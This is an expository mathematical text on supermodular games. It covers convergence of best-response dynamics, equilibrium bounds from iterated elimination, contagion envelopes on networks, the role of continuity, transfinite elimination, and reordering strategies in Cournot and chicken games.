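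In a supermodular game with one pure equilibrium, best-response play leads to that equilibrium under any rule for who adjusts when, provided that every player keeps getting turns. Suppose three firms compete, and each firm's best-response price is 3 plus an eighth of the sum of the other two prices. In the only equilibrium, all three charge 4. But if firm 3 starts at 0 and never gets a turn, the other two firms' prices approach about 3.43 as they keep adjusting to each other. Kukushkin (2014), in *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, uses the term "totally inclusive" for one-at-a-time paths on which, however long play has lasted, every player will be best responding again at some later point. This condition excludes the path on which firm 3 stays at 0.

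### Bounds that hold every path

If players start at their highest strategies and all switch to their highest best responses in every round, play falls through the upper bounds from the elimination argument, b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. If they start at their lowest strategies and use their lowest best responses, it rises through the lower bounds, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.

Now let play start at any profile x₀ and let the players revise simultaneously, choosing any best response when they have several. The starting profile lies between a₀ and b₀. If xₖ lies between aₖ and bₖ, then

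aₖ₊₁ = L(aₖ) ≤ L(xₖ) ≤ xₖ₊₁ ≤ H(xₖ) ≤ H(bₖ) = bₖ₊₁.

The inner inequalities hold because xₖ₊₁ consists of best responses to xₖ, and every best response lies between the lowest and the highest. The outer inequalities hold because L and H are nondecreasing. So the path stays between the falling sequence and the rising one in every round. Both sequences converge to equilibria, so if there is only one equilibrium, the path converges to it too.

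The argument needs one more step when players revise at different times. Suppose that from some date on, all strategies lie between aₖ and bₖ. Any player who then revises chooses a strategy between her components of aₖ₊₁ and bₖ₊₁, no matter who else revises at the same time. Once every player has revised, the whole profile lies between these tighter bounds. It stays there because later revisions are also best responses to strategies between aₖ and bₖ. Milgrom and Roberts use the same induction for a much wider class of learning processes. In a game with finitely many strategies, the bounds stop changing after finitely many rounds, so if the equilibrium is unique, play reaches it exactly and stays there.

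### Why some paths zigzag

Paths can also be monotone when they start somewhere other than the top or bottom. Vives and Vravosinos report a result from Vives (1990) that simultaneous play falls to an equilibrium from any profile x with L(x) ≤ x, and rises to one from any profile with H(x) ≥ x. If L(x) ≤ x, applying L to both sides gives L(L(x)) ≤ L(x), so players who use their lowest best responses go down again in every later round.

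In the price game, prices fall in every round if both firms start at or above their best responses. Starting above the equilibrium price of 4 is not enough. From (6, 4.2), for example, firm 2 raises its price to 4.5, its best response to 6, while firm 1 cuts its price to 4.05.

The starting point (6, 0) is more extreme because one firm charges the maximum and the other charges nothing. Each firm then responds to a price that its rival is about to change.

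| Round | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Bounds on each price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 to 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 3 to 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.125 | 3.75 | 3.75 to 4.125 |
| 3 | 3.9375 | 4.03125 | 3.9375 to 4.03125 |

Firm 1 cuts its price from 6 to 3, which is below the equilibrium price, then raises it to 4.125, which is above it, and then cuts it again. Firm 2 does the opposite. In every round, one firm is at the lower bound and the other is at the upper bound, so no path from any other starting point can get further from equilibrium.

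The zigzag combines two monotone sequences. One starts at firm 1's initial price of 6 and falls over successive rounds as firm 2 responds with 4.5, firm 1 with 4.125 and firm 2 with 4.03125. The other starts at firm 2's initial price of 0 and rises through 3, 3.75 and 3.9375. The firms switch sequences every round.

If the firms take turns, prices follow only one of the sequences. When firm 1 moves first from (6, 0), it replaces its price of 6 before firm 2 responds, so prices rise just as they do when both firms start at 0. When firm 2 moves first, it responds to 6 by charging 4.5, and prices then fall to 4.125, about 4.03 and so on. Both orders lead to 4 because the rising and falling sequences have the same limit.

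### What happens without uniqueness

In the coordination game, firms that start with different standards and revise simultaneously swap them forever. This is possible because the two best-response sequences, one starting with both firms on the old standard and the other with both on the new one, have different limits. Each standard is the best response to itself, so neither sequence ever moves. If the firms take turns, the first to move adopts the other's standard, and neither switches again.

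Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, gives an example with a continuum of equilibria. Two players choose efforts between 0 and 1, and each receives the smaller of the two efforts minus a cost of c per unit of her own effort, where c is between 0 and 1. Each player's best response is to match the other, so any common level of effort is an equilibrium. Players who start at 0.2 and 0.7 and revise simultaneously swap efforts forever. The general bounds on play are the smallest and largest equilibria, here (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they allow any effort, although these players never go below 0.2 or above 0.7. The tighter bounds (0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7) are also equilibria, and Olszewski shows how to find such equilibrium bounds for any starting profile in a supermodular game whose highest and lowest best responses are continuous.

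The example is a simplified version of a model from Milgrom and Roberts, in which a team of managers shares a single payoff, the firm's profit. The profit-maximizing plan is always an equilibrium of the managers' game. If it is the only one, managers who each adjust their own decisions will reach it without explicit coordination. If there are other equilibria, the team may get stuck at a worse plan.

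Best-response dynamics can cycle forever even when a game has only one pure equilibrium. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) adds a third option, "out", to matching pennies. Both players get 2 if both choose out, and both get 0 if only one does. The only pure equilibrium is (out, out). But a player who expects the other to choose heads or tails prefers to win the coin game and get 1 than to choose out and get 0. If play starts with two heads, it cycles through the four combinations of heads and tails forever, whether the players revise together or in turn. Echenique proves that in a finite game with unique best responses and one pure equilibrium, simultaneous play has no such cycles if and only if some order on the strategy profiles makes best responses increasing.

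### One-at-a-time paths with several equilibria

The coordination game suggests that play will settle if players take turns, and with two players it does. Suppose that each player has a single best response to any strategy of the other and that player 2 has just raised her strategy. Player 1's current strategy was a best response to her old one, so he can only move upward. Her next move must then be upward too, and so on. Play therefore moves in one direction from the second move onwards, so it must stop if there are finitely many strategies.

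*Approximate Nash equilibrium under the single crossing conditions* (Kukushkin, 2013) proves a more general version of this result. It covers two-player games in which each strategy set is totally ordered and has a highest and a lowest element, and it allows players who respond only when they can gain more than a small amount ε. In the price game, if the firms start at (6, 0), firm 1 moves first and ε is 0.01, play ends after four moves at about (3.94, 3.98). Firm 1 could still gain about 0.007 by moving again, but this is less than ε, so it doesn't move.

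With three players, taking turns no longer guarantees that best responses reach an equilibrium. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1 and gets 1 if she matches one particular other player and 0 otherwise. Player 1 wants to match player 3, player 2 wants to match player 1, and player 3 wants to match player 2. The game is supermodular, and its pure equilibria are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). If play starts at (1, 0, 0) and the players move in the order 2, 1, 3, it goes through (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and then returns to (1, 0, 0). Each player has moved twice, and each move was her only best response. If player 1 had moved first, play would have reached (0, 0, 0) in one step.

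Kukushkin shows that, under the same allowance for small gains, some finite sequence of best responses leads from any profile to an equilibrium when strategy sets are totally ordered and have highest and lowest elements. Other sequences may still cycle. Without a total order, as when strategies have several components, some finite games have starting profiles from which no path reaches an equilibrium if players move one at a time.

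Stronger convergence results need further assumptions about the game. Kandori and Rob (1995), in *Evolution of Equilibria in the Long-Run*, study populations whose members switch to best responses and occasionally experiment. They prove that without the experiments, every best-response path reaches an equilibrium if the game is finite, symmetric and strictly supermodular and each strategy is a single number. Kukushkin (2005), in *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions*, replaces symmetry with reciprocity. In the simplest case, each player responds to a weighted sum of the others' strategies, and the weight player i puts on player j equals the weight j puts on i. For example, suppose each resident in a block of flats chooses how loudly to play music and turns it up when the neighbours are louder. If sound travels equally well in both directions between any two flats,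 and there are finitely many volume settings, every best-response path on which residents adjust one at a time ends at an equilibrium. The three-player cycle violates reciprocity because player 2 responds to player 1 but player 1 does not respond to player 2.

The proof relies on a potential, which is a function of the whole strategy profile that increases whenever one player switches to a best response from a strategy that was not one. The price game has a simple potential:

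P(p₁, p₂) = 12p₁ + 12p₂ − 2p₁² − 2p₂² + p₁p₂.

When one firm changes its price, P changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. If the firms start at (6, 0) and firm 1 moves first, P rises from 0 to 18, then to about 46.1 and 47.9, and approaches its maximum of 48 at (4, 4). When firms move one at a time, play can't return to an earlier profile, because P would have to fall. In the coordination game, the firms' common payoff is a potential. If their choices don't match, a switch by one firm raises the payoff from 0 to 2 or 3, but a simultaneous switch by both leaves it at 0. A potential therefore doesn't rule out cycles when players move at the same time.

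### Contagion up and contagion down

Even if a path never settles, its starting point limits where it can go. Neary found these limits for games in which each player has two actions and always has a unique best response, using two artificial processes. In contagion up, only players who want to switch from the lower action to the higher one may do so, and they move one at a time until nobody wants to. Contagion down is the reverse. Starting from a profile x, contagion up ends at the profile U(x) and contagion down ends at D(x).

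The order of moves within each process doesn't matter. One player's upward switch can't make another's less attractive, so a player who wants to move up still wants to when her turn comes. Each process ends after at most n moves in a game with n players, because nobody switches twice. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) contains a closely related result for upward paths. If one such path leads from x to y and another from x to z, there is also one from x to the join of y and z.

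U(x) and D(x) need not be equilibria, but running one process after the other always produces an equilibrium. After contagion down, nobody wants to switch down. The upward switches that follow can only make the higher action more attractive, so still nobody wants to switch down. When those switches end, nobody wants to switch in either direction, so U(D(x)) is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning in reverse, so is D(U(x)). U(D(x)) is never above D(U(x)), and Neary calls the set of equilibria from U(D(x)) up to D(U(x)) the equilibrium envelope of x.

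These two equilibria are the lowest and highest that one-at-a-time best responses can reach from x. Players who still choose the higher action at D(x) prefer it there, so they also prefer it at any profile above D(x) and never give it up. Play therefore never falls below D(x), and by the same reasoning it never rises above U(x). If play reaches an equilibrium z, then D(x) ≤ z, and applying contagion up to both sides gives U(D(x)) ≤ U(z) = z. The upper limit follows in the same way.

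The envelope can only shrink as play continues. Let y be the profile after any group of players has switched to best responses at x. Then D(x) ≤ y, so applying contagion down and then up to both gives U(D(x)) ≤ U(D(y)). This means the lower end can't fall, and similarly the upper end can't rise. The group can be any size, so this holds for every revision order. Each time the envelope shrinks, its two ends differ in at least one fewer player's action, so it can change at most n times. If the game has only one equilibrium, every envelope contains just that equilibrium from the start.

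### Six players on a network

Neary illustrates these results with six players who choose between two actions, here called the old and new standards. Players 1, 6, 2, 4 and 5 form a line in that order, and player 3 is linked only to player 2. On each link, the two players get 0.6 each if both use the old standard, 0.4 each if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. A player therefore prefers the new standard if more than 60% of her neighbours use it. Players 1, 3 and 5 copy their only neighbour. Players 4 and 6 prefer the new standard only if both their neighbours use it, and player 2 prefers it if at least two of her three neighbours do.

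There are four equilibria. In the first, everyone uses the old standard, and in the second, everyone uses the new one. In the third, only players 2, 3, 4 and 5 use the new standard, and in the fourth, only players 1, 2, 3 and 6 do. The last two can't be ranked. In their meet, only players 2 and 3 use the new standard. This is not an equilibrium, but contagion down from it leads to the equilibrium where everyone uses the old standard. In general, contagion down from the meet of two equilibria leads to the largest equilibrium below both, and contagion up from the join leads to the smallest equilibrium above both. Zhou's theorem shows that these equilibria exist, and contagion gives a way to compute them.

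Suppose players 2, 4, 5 and 6 start with the new standard. Players 1 and 3 want to adopt it, and player 6 wants to drop it. Contagion up leads everyone to the new standard. In contagion down, player 6 drops it first, followed by players 2, 4 and 5. The envelope therefore includes all four equilibria, but a single revision can shrink it.

| First player to revise | New-standard users in the lowest reachable equilibrium | New-standard users in the highest reachable equilibrium |
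|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | None | All six |
| Player 3, to new | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | All six |
| Player 6, to old | None | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| Player 1, to new | All six | All six |

An equilibrium inside the envelope may still be unreachable. If players switch one at a time from this starting point, they can't reach the equilibrium where players 1, 2, 3 and 6 use the new standard. Player 4 would have to drop the new standard, which she does only after player 2 has, and player 2 drops it only while player 3 is using the old one. Once players 2, 3 and 4 are all using the old standard, neither player 2 nor player 3 will switch back before the other does.

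If all six players revise simultaneously from the same starting point, play never settles. In the first round, players 1 and 3 adopt the new standard and player 6 drops it. From then on, players 1 and 6 swap standards in every round, because each responds to the standard the other used in the previous round. The first round raises the lower end of the envelope to the equilibrium in which players 2, 3, 4 and 5 use the new standard, and the envelope doesn't change after that. Those four players keep the new standard throughout the cycle.

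If each player's actions are totally ordered and best responses are unique, all but one of Neary's results extend to games with more than two actions, though one of those needs a mild qualification. The result not known to extend is the theorem that, for any two ranked equilibria, some starting profile has an envelope with exactly those two equilibria as its ends. Its proof depends on there being only two actions, and whether it holds with more is an open question.

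## What does continuity do, and what fails without it?

Condition A2 requires payoffs to be order upper semicontinuous in a player's own strategy, which guarantees that she has a highest and a lowest best response. It also requires them to be order continuous in the other players' strategies, which guarantees that the bounds from repeated elimination converge to equilibria. If the first requirement fails, a game may have no equilibrium. If only the second fails, an equilibrium still exists, but elimination and best-response play may both converge to something other than an equilibrium.

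### When a player has a highest best response

Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Each player's payoff equals her own number, except that choosing 1 gives a payoff of 0. Neither player's payoff depends on the other's choice, so increasing differences hold trivially. But the payoff approaches 1 as the choice rises towards 1 and then drops to 0, which violates upper semicontinuity. Every choice below 1 does worse than a slightly higher one, and 1 does worse than any number strictly between 0 and 1. Neither player therefore has a best response, so the game has no equilibrium, and a single round of elimination removes every strategy.

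A player may also have best responses but no highest one. If every choice below 1 gave a payoff of 1, and 1 itself gave a payoff of 0, all the numbers below 1 would be best responses. An upward jump at the limit doesn't cause this problem. If choosing 1 gave a payoff of 2, then 1 would be the best response.

Upper semicontinuity and an upper bound on payoffs guarantee a maximum on a complete lattice when strategies are single numbers, but not when some strategies are unranked. Milgrom and Roberts give an example suggested by Michihiro Kandori, in which the lattice contains (0, 0), (1, 1) and every pair of positive numbers that add up to 1. Any two different pairs on this diagonal are unranked. Within the lattice, their join is (1, 1) and their meet is (0, 0), so the lattice is complete. No chain has more than three points, so every function on the lattice is order continuous. Yet the function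 x₁ − x₂ has no maximum. It equals 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and gets as close to 1 as we like along the diagonal, but it would equal 1 only at (1, 0), which is not in the lattice.

A supermodular function f always has a maximum on this lattice. Its values at any two different points on the diagonal add up to at most f(0, 0) + f(1, 1), so at most one diagonal point can have a value above the average of these two end values. The value at every other diagonal point is no higher than the larger end value, so the maximum is either at that one point or at an end. This argument doesn't apply to x₁ − x₂, which isn't supermodular because its values at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) add up to 1.4, while its values at the ends add up to 0. The function x₁ + x₂ is supermodular on this lattice and reaches its maximum of 2 at (1, 1).

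Milgrom and Roberts's Theorem 1 extends this to every complete lattice: an order upper semicontinuous, supermodular function has a maximum. To see why, subtract a constant so that the least upper bound of f is 0, and choose strategies x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on with payoffs of at least −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on. Supermodularity gives

f(x ∧ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y) − f(x ∨ y) ≥ f(x) + f(y),

because f(x ∨ y) can't exceed 0. The meet of two strategies therefore falls short of 0 by no more than their two shortfalls combined. Now start from xₙ and take the meet with xₙ₊₁, then with xₙ₊₂, and so on. These meets form a falling chain, and their shortfalls never exceed 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + …, which equals 2/2ⁿ. By upper semicontinuity, neither does the shortfall of their limit, yₙ. The limits yₙ themselves rise with n, because each is a meet of fewer strategies than the one before. Upper semicontinuity applies again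 to this rising chain, and the strategy at its end has no shortfall, so it is a maximum.

Theorem 2 states that the maximizers form a complete sublattice, which means that the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of any set of maximizers are also maximizers. Topkis's monotonicity theorem proves this for two maximizers. Along an infinite chain of maximizers, upper semicontinuity prevents the payoff from dropping at the limit, so the limit is also a maximizer. Milgrom and Roberts combine these two facts using Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for finding maximal elements in infinite ordered sets. The least upper bound of all the best responses is therefore the highest best response, and their greatest lower bound is the lowest.

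Yu found that Zhou's proof wrongly assumes that a subset of a lattice is closed in the interval topology whenever it contains the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of each of its nonempty subsets. Yu's counterexample is a lattice shaped like Kandori's, with infinitely many unranked points between a bottom and a top. If we remove one of the unranked points, the remaining set still contains all these bounds, but it isn't closed, because the only closed sets are the finite ones and the whole lattice.

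### Why the bounds converge to equilibria

The upper bounds in the elimination argument fall from round to round and approach a limit. Milgrom and Roberts prove by contradiction that the limit is an equilibrium. If it weren't, some player could gain by deviating from it. They conclude "by (A2)" that the player would also gain from the same deviation in some finite round, which is impossible because the player's bound in that round is a best response. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from A2 alone. The player's own bound and the other players' bounds both change between rounds, while A2 only covers the case where one changes and the other stays fixed.

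The gap matters because a function can be continuous in each variable separately without being continuous in both together. Suppose x and y lie between 0 and 1, and a player who chooses x against y receives

f(x, y) = 2xy/(x² + y²) + x/2,

where the first term is 0 if x and y are both 0. This payoff is continuous in x for every fixed y, and in y for every fixed x. When y is small but positive, the best response is close to y and earns slightly more than 1. The best response therefore approaches 0 as y does. But when y equals 0, the payoff is just x/2, and the best response is 1. The limit of the best responses is not a best response to the limit.

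This payoff doesn't have increasing differences. Increasing x from 0 to 0.1 raises the payoff by 1.05 when y is 0.1, but by only about 0.25 when y is 1. In a supermodular game, increasing differences rule out this kind of failure.

To fill in the step, take one player with payoff f. Let uₖ be her own upper bound after k rounds and vₖ the upper bounds of the other players, and let u and v be the limits. Since uₖ₊₁ is a best response to vₖ,

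f(uₖ₊₁, vₖ) ≥ f(x, vₖ) for every strategy x.

As k grows, the right side converges to f(x, v) by order continuity in the others' strategies. On the left, both arguments change. But uₖ₊₁ is at or above u, and vₖ is at or below v₀, the highest profile the others had at the start. Increasing differences therefore give

f(uₖ₊₁, vₖ) − f(u, vₖ) ≤ f(uₖ₊₁, v₀) − f(u, v₀).

Only the player's own strategy changes on the right side of this inequality, so by upper semicontinuity the right side is at most 0 in the limit. On the left side, f(u, vₖ) converges to f(u, v), so the payoff f(uₖ₊₁, vₖ) can't stay above f(u, v) by any fixed amount. With the best-response inequality, this gives f(u, v) ≥ f(x, v) for every x, so u is a best response to v. The same holds for every player, so the limit is an equilibrium. The same argument with the order reversed covers the lower bounds.

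### A unique equilibrium that elimination misses

A single jump in the best response can make the conclusion fail. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and player i receives −(xᵢ − r(xⱼ))², where xⱼ is the other player's choice and

- r(x) = x/2 if x is at most 1/2;
- r(x) = 1/4 + x/2 if x is above 1/2.

Player i's only best response to the other player's choice xⱼ is r(xⱼ). As xⱼ falls towards 1/2, r(xⱼ) also falls towards 1/2, but r(1/2) = 1/4.

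The game meets every condition except order continuity in the other player's strategy. Each player chooses a single number from a closed interval, and her payoff is continuous in her own choice. Raising that choice from x′ to x changes her payoff by 2(x − x′)r(xⱼ) − (x² − x′²). This change never decreases as xⱼ rises, because r is nondecreasing, so increasing differences hold. Continuity fails only at xⱼ = 1/2. A player who chooses 1/2 gets a payoff that approaches 0 as xⱼ falls towards 1/2 but equals −1/16 at xⱼ = 1/2.

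The only equilibrium is (0, 0). The function r(x) is less than x for every positive x, so if an equilibrium had x₁ positive and at least as large as x₂, then x₁ = r(x₂) ≤ r(x₁) < x₁, which is impossible. The same argument applies if x₂ is larger.

Best-response play from (1, 1) doesn't converge to the equilibrium, (0, 0). If both players revise simultaneously, they choose 3/4, then 5/8, then 9/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. The limit, (1/2, 1/2), isn't an equilibrium, since each player would rather choose 1/4. If play starts at (1/2, 1/2), both players choose 1/4, then 1/8, and so on towards 0. Play from (1, 0) doesn't converge at all. It moves to (0, 3/4), then (5/8, 0), then (0, 9/16), and ends up alternating between points near (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2).

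Elimination fails too. After k rounds, the upper bound is 1/2 + 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, and the lower bound is still 0. No choice x between 0 and 1/2 is ever eliminated, because any lower choice does worse than x against an opponent who chooses slightly more than 1/2, when the best response is above 1/2, and any higher choice does worse than x against an opponent who chooses 0. After every finite round, 0 and some choices just above 1/2 remain. Lotteries can't eliminate x either, because payoffs are concave in a player's own choice, so a lottery never does better than its average. The serially undominated strategies are therefore all the numbers from 0 to 1/2, and the game isn't dominance solvable even though it has only one equilibrium.

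### Continuing past infinity

After all the finite rounds, each player knows that the other will choose at most 1/2. Best responses to such choices are at most 1/4, so the players can start eliminating again. Mathematicians number these further rounds using ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and then ω + ω. At ω and ω + ω, which have no immediate predecessor, a strategy remains if it has survived every earlier round.

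| Round | Highest surviving choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 5/8 |
| ω | 1/2 |
| ω + 1 | 1/4 |
| ω + 2 | 1/8 |
| ω + ω | 0 |

Transfinite elimination works in any game that satisfies A1, A3 and A4 and in which players always have highest and lowest best responses. The lemma about a single round of elimination doesn't use continuity in the others' strategies, so each new round can replace the upper bound with the highest best response to it and the lower bound with the lowest best response to it. The upper bound can't fall forever, because it would eventually run out of new points in the lattice. When it stops, it equals the highest best response to itself, so it is an equilibrium. The lower bound also stops at an equilibrium, by the same argument. If the game has only one pure equilibrium, both bounds end at it.

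Lippman, Mamer and McCardle (1987) applied this idea to best-response play in *Comparative statics in non-cooperative games via transfinitely iterated play*. They assume that each player's strategies form a complete lattice and that the joint best-response function is nondecreasing. If the function also rises with a parameter, such as the level of demand, their process "converges" and shows which way the equilibrium moves. When the parameter rises, best responses starting from the old equilibrium can only go up. At each limit stage, play continues from the least upper bound of all earlier strategy profiles. It eventually reaches a new equilibrium at or above the old one.

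Tarski's theorem also has proofs that use ordinals instead of the original argument. Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, obtain the fixed points as limits of transfinite sequences that eventually stop changing. Echenique, in *A Short and Constructive Proof of Tarski's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives a shorter proof that also applies when a point has several images, as when players have several best responses.

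Tarski's theorem therefore still guarantees a largest and a smallest equilibrium when payoffs are discontinuous in the others' strategies, if highest and lowest best responses exist. In the example, (0, 0) is the only profile in which neither player's choice exceeds her best response, so Tarski's formula gives the equilibrium immediately. Yu's existence theorem likewise assumes upper semicontinuity only in a player's own strategy, but it also requires the set of feasible profiles to be compact.

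Requiring transfinite rounds hinders learning more than reasoning. Players who fully understand the game could carry out the transfinite argument in their heads, but players who learn by adjusting to each other complete only finitely many rounds. If both start above 1/2 in this game, they stay above 1/2 forever.

### Limits from any starting point

Olszewski studies the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂, … produced by repeatedly applying an increasing function F on a complete lattice to an arbitrary starting point x₀. The sequence need not be monotone and may not converge. Let sₖ be the least upper bound of xₖ and all later terms. The sₖ never rise, because each leaves out a term that the previous one included, and their limit s is the limit superior of the sequence. The limit inferior is the corresponding limit of the greatest lower bounds.

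The limit superior may not be a fixed point. In Olszewski's example, the lattice consists of (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1), ordered component by component. F swaps (1, 0) and (0, 1), sends (1, 1) and (2, 1) to (2, 1), and sends (0, 0) and (−1, 0) to (−1, 0). A sequence that starts at (0, 1) alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever. Its limit superior is their join, (1, 1), but F moves it to the fixed point (2, 1). Its limit inferior is their meet, (0, 0), which F moves to the fixed point (−1, 0).

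Olszewski proves that if F is continuous along rising and falling sequences, repeatedly applying F to the limit superior, s, leads to a fixed point. If sₖ is the least upper bound of the terms from xₖ onwards, then F(sₖ) is at or above every term from xₖ₊₁ onwards, so F(sₖ) ≥ sₖ₊₁ ≥ s. As k grows, continuity gives F(s) ≥ s. Repeatedly applying F to s then produces a rising sequence, and by continuity its limit is a fixed point. The limit inferior leads down to a fixed point in the same way. These two fixed points are the tightest fixed-point bounds on the later terms of the sequence. If F has only one fixed point, they coincide, and the sequence converges to it from any start.

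*The Algebra of Iterative Constructions* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the limit superior is already a fixed point. F must be continuous along falling sequences, and it must preserve the least upper bound of every nonempty countable set, whether or not the set's points are ranked. Olszewski's example violates the second requirement, because F sends the least upper bound of (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (2, 1), while the least upper bound of their images is (1, 1). Batz and colleagues checked their proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

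A player's highest best response can jump even when payoffs are continuous. Suppose a player chooses x from 0 to 1 and receives x(y − 1/2), where y is the other player's choice. Her best response is 0 when y is below 1/2 and 1 when y is above it, and every choice is a best response when y is exactly 1/2. Her highest best response therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as y rises to 1/2, but stays at 1 as y falls to 1/2. Her lowest best response jumps only as y falls to 1/2, from 1 to 0.

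Olszewski notes that, in general, continuous payoffs make the highest best response continuous along falling sequences and the lowest continuous along rising ones. Milgrom and Roberts need only these two cases, because they follow the highest best responses down from the top of the lattice and the lowest ones up from the bottom. From an arbitrary starting point, the upper bound may have to rise or the lower bound fall. In a game with continuous payoffs that Olszewski constructs, the upper bound rises to (2, 2) and stops there, even though each player's highest best response to 2 is 3.

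Balbus, Olszewski and colleagues (2023), in *A Tarski-Kantorovich Theorem for Correspondences*, extend the bounds to mappings that can send one point to several, and show that without continuity a sequence may have no tightest fixed-point bound. In their example, every number from 0 up to but not including 1 is a fixed point, and a sequence starting at 1 rises through 3/2 and 5/3 towards 2. Each fixed point below 1 is a lower bound, but there is no largest one, and the only other fixed point is 3. Transfinite iteration solves the problem, because the sequence reaches 2 at step ω and 3 at the next step. Olszewski (2021), in *On Convergence of Sequences in Complete Lattices*, had already proved that transfinite iteration of any increasing function on a complete lattice, even a discontinuous one, leads to such bounds.

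### Finite games and the role of concavity

A game with finitely many players and strategies satisfies A2 automatically. A finite chain contains its own limit, so payoffs can't jump there. *Abstract Interpretation of Supermodular Games* (2015) makes this point about upper semicontinuity. Finite strategy sets aren't enough if there are infinitely many players. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1, and choosing 1 pays 1 if infinitely many others choose it and −1 otherwise. Start with everyone at 1 and switch the players to 0 one after another. At every finite stage, infinitely many players still choose 1, but in the limit nobody does, so the payoff from choosing 1 drops from 1 to −1.

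If the firms in the price game can charge only whole-number prices, elimination finishes after finitely many rounds. The best response becomes the whole number closest to 3 + p/4, where p is the rival's price. The first round leaves the prices 3, 4 and 5, and the second leaves only 4.

Restricting players to a finite grid doesn't fix the discontinuous example, though. If the players can choose only multiples of 1/8, the game satisfies A2 but gains two equilibria, (1/8, 1/8) and (5/8, 5/8). At (5/8, 5/8), each player would like to choose 9/16, and no available choice is closer to that than 5/8. On a finer grid of equally spaced choices, it is still an equilibrium for both players to choose the lowest grid point above 1/2. Elimination and best-response play from the top therefore still stop near 1/2, but this is consistent with the theorem because the finite game has more than one equilibrium.

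None of these proofs requires payoffs to be concave or strategy sets to be convex. Standard existence proofs use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each player's set of best responses to be convex. If a payoff has equally high peaks at 1 and 3 and is lower in between, the best responses are 1 and 3 but not 2, so Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply. The lattice argument needs only the lowest and highest best responses, which are 1 and 3 here. Concavity also can't replace continuity, since each player's payoff is strictly concave in her own choice in the game where elimination stalls at 1/2.

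## How much depends on the order of strategies and the exact form of payoffs?

The analyst chooses how to order each player's strategies, and a poor choice can hide complementarity. But the choice doesn't affect which strategies survive elimination or where best-response play leads, because dominance and best responses don't depend on the order. The main results depend only on which outcomes each player prefers, not on the exact size of the payoffs, so they can be proved under assumptions weaker than the four conditions.

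### Stocks or yearly investment

In the multi-year arms race, a country's payoff in each year is a concave benefit from having more arms than its opponent, minus a convex cost of that year's investment. Milgrom and Roberts point out that the game is supermodular if the analyst ranks strategies by the stock of arms in each year, but not if she ranks them by yearly investment.

A two-year example shows why. Suppose that weapons never wear out and that, against a given opponent, owning one weapon in the second year is worth 3 and owning two is worth 5. Under the investment order, buying one weapon in the first year, (1, 0), and buying one in the second, (0, 1), have meet (0, 0) and join (1, 1). In the second year, each plan is worth 3, the meet is worth 0 and the join is worth 5. The costs and first-year benefits cancel out, so supermodularity would require 3 + 3 ≤ 0 + 5, which is false. The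 condition fails because buying a weapon in the first year reduces the value of buying another in the second from 3 to 2.

Under the stock order, each year's benefit depends only on that year's stock, so the benefits cancel out and only costs remain. For example, the stocks (1, 1), with one weapon bought in the first year, and (0, 2), with two bought in the second, have meet (0, 1) and join (1, 2). First-year costs cancel out. Second-year purchases are 0 and 2 in the original plans, but 1 in both the meet and the join. Supermodularity therefore requires 2C(1) ≤ C(0) + C(2), which holds because the cost is convex.

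### Reversing one player's order

In Cournot competition, firms choose quantities instead of prices. Suppose there are two firms with no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output, even when that is negative. Firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). The cross-partial is −1, and firm 1's best response, 6 − q₂/2, falls as firm 2 produces more.

The game becomes supermodular if we rank firm 2's outputs from high to low, so that firm 2 "raises" its strategy by producing less. With s₂ = −q₂, firm 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ + s₂) and firm 2 earns −s₂(12 − q₁ + s₂), so both cross-partials are +1. In the only equilibrium each firm produces 4, so the game is dominance solvable. If each firm can produce up to 12, eliminating dominated outputs in successive rounds leaves 0 to 6, 3 to 6, 3 to 4.5 and then 3.75 to 4.5, halving the range each time. Milgrom and Roberts credit Vives with the general result, which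 allows any continuous cost functions and any demand for which one firm's marginal revenue falls when the other produces more.

They use the same reversal in a model of oil drilling by Hendricks and Kovenock. Two firms own similar tracts of land, and if one drills early, the other learns whether there is oil without paying to drill. Each firm therefore has more reason to wait when the other is more likely to drill. The game is supermodular if frequent early drilling counts as a high strategy for one firm and a low strategy for the other.

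Reversing a player's strategy order also changes what the largest and smallest equilibria mean. In the game of chicken, let daring be the higher strategy for player 1 and yielding the higher one for player 2. Switching from yielding to daring changes player 1's payoff by −2 if player 2 dares and by +1 if player 2 yields. Switching from daring to yielding changes player 2's payoff by −1 if player 1 yields and by +2 if player 1 dares. With these orders, the game is supermodular, and its two pure equilibria are the highest and lowest profiles. The highest is the best equilibrium for player 1 and the worst for player 2. Milgrom and Roberts show that this conflict arises whenever some players gain and others lose as their opponents raise their strategies.

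If daring is the higher strategy for both players, neither of the two equilibria of chicken is higher than the other, so there is no largest or smallest one. Roy and Sabarwal (2008), in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set*, prove more generally that when best responses fall as opponents' strategies rise, the equilibria form a complete lattice only if there is exactly one.

### Why reversal fails with three firms

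With three Cournot firms, each pair would need opposite orders. But if firm 2's order is the reverse of firm 1's, firm 3's cannot be the reverse of both.

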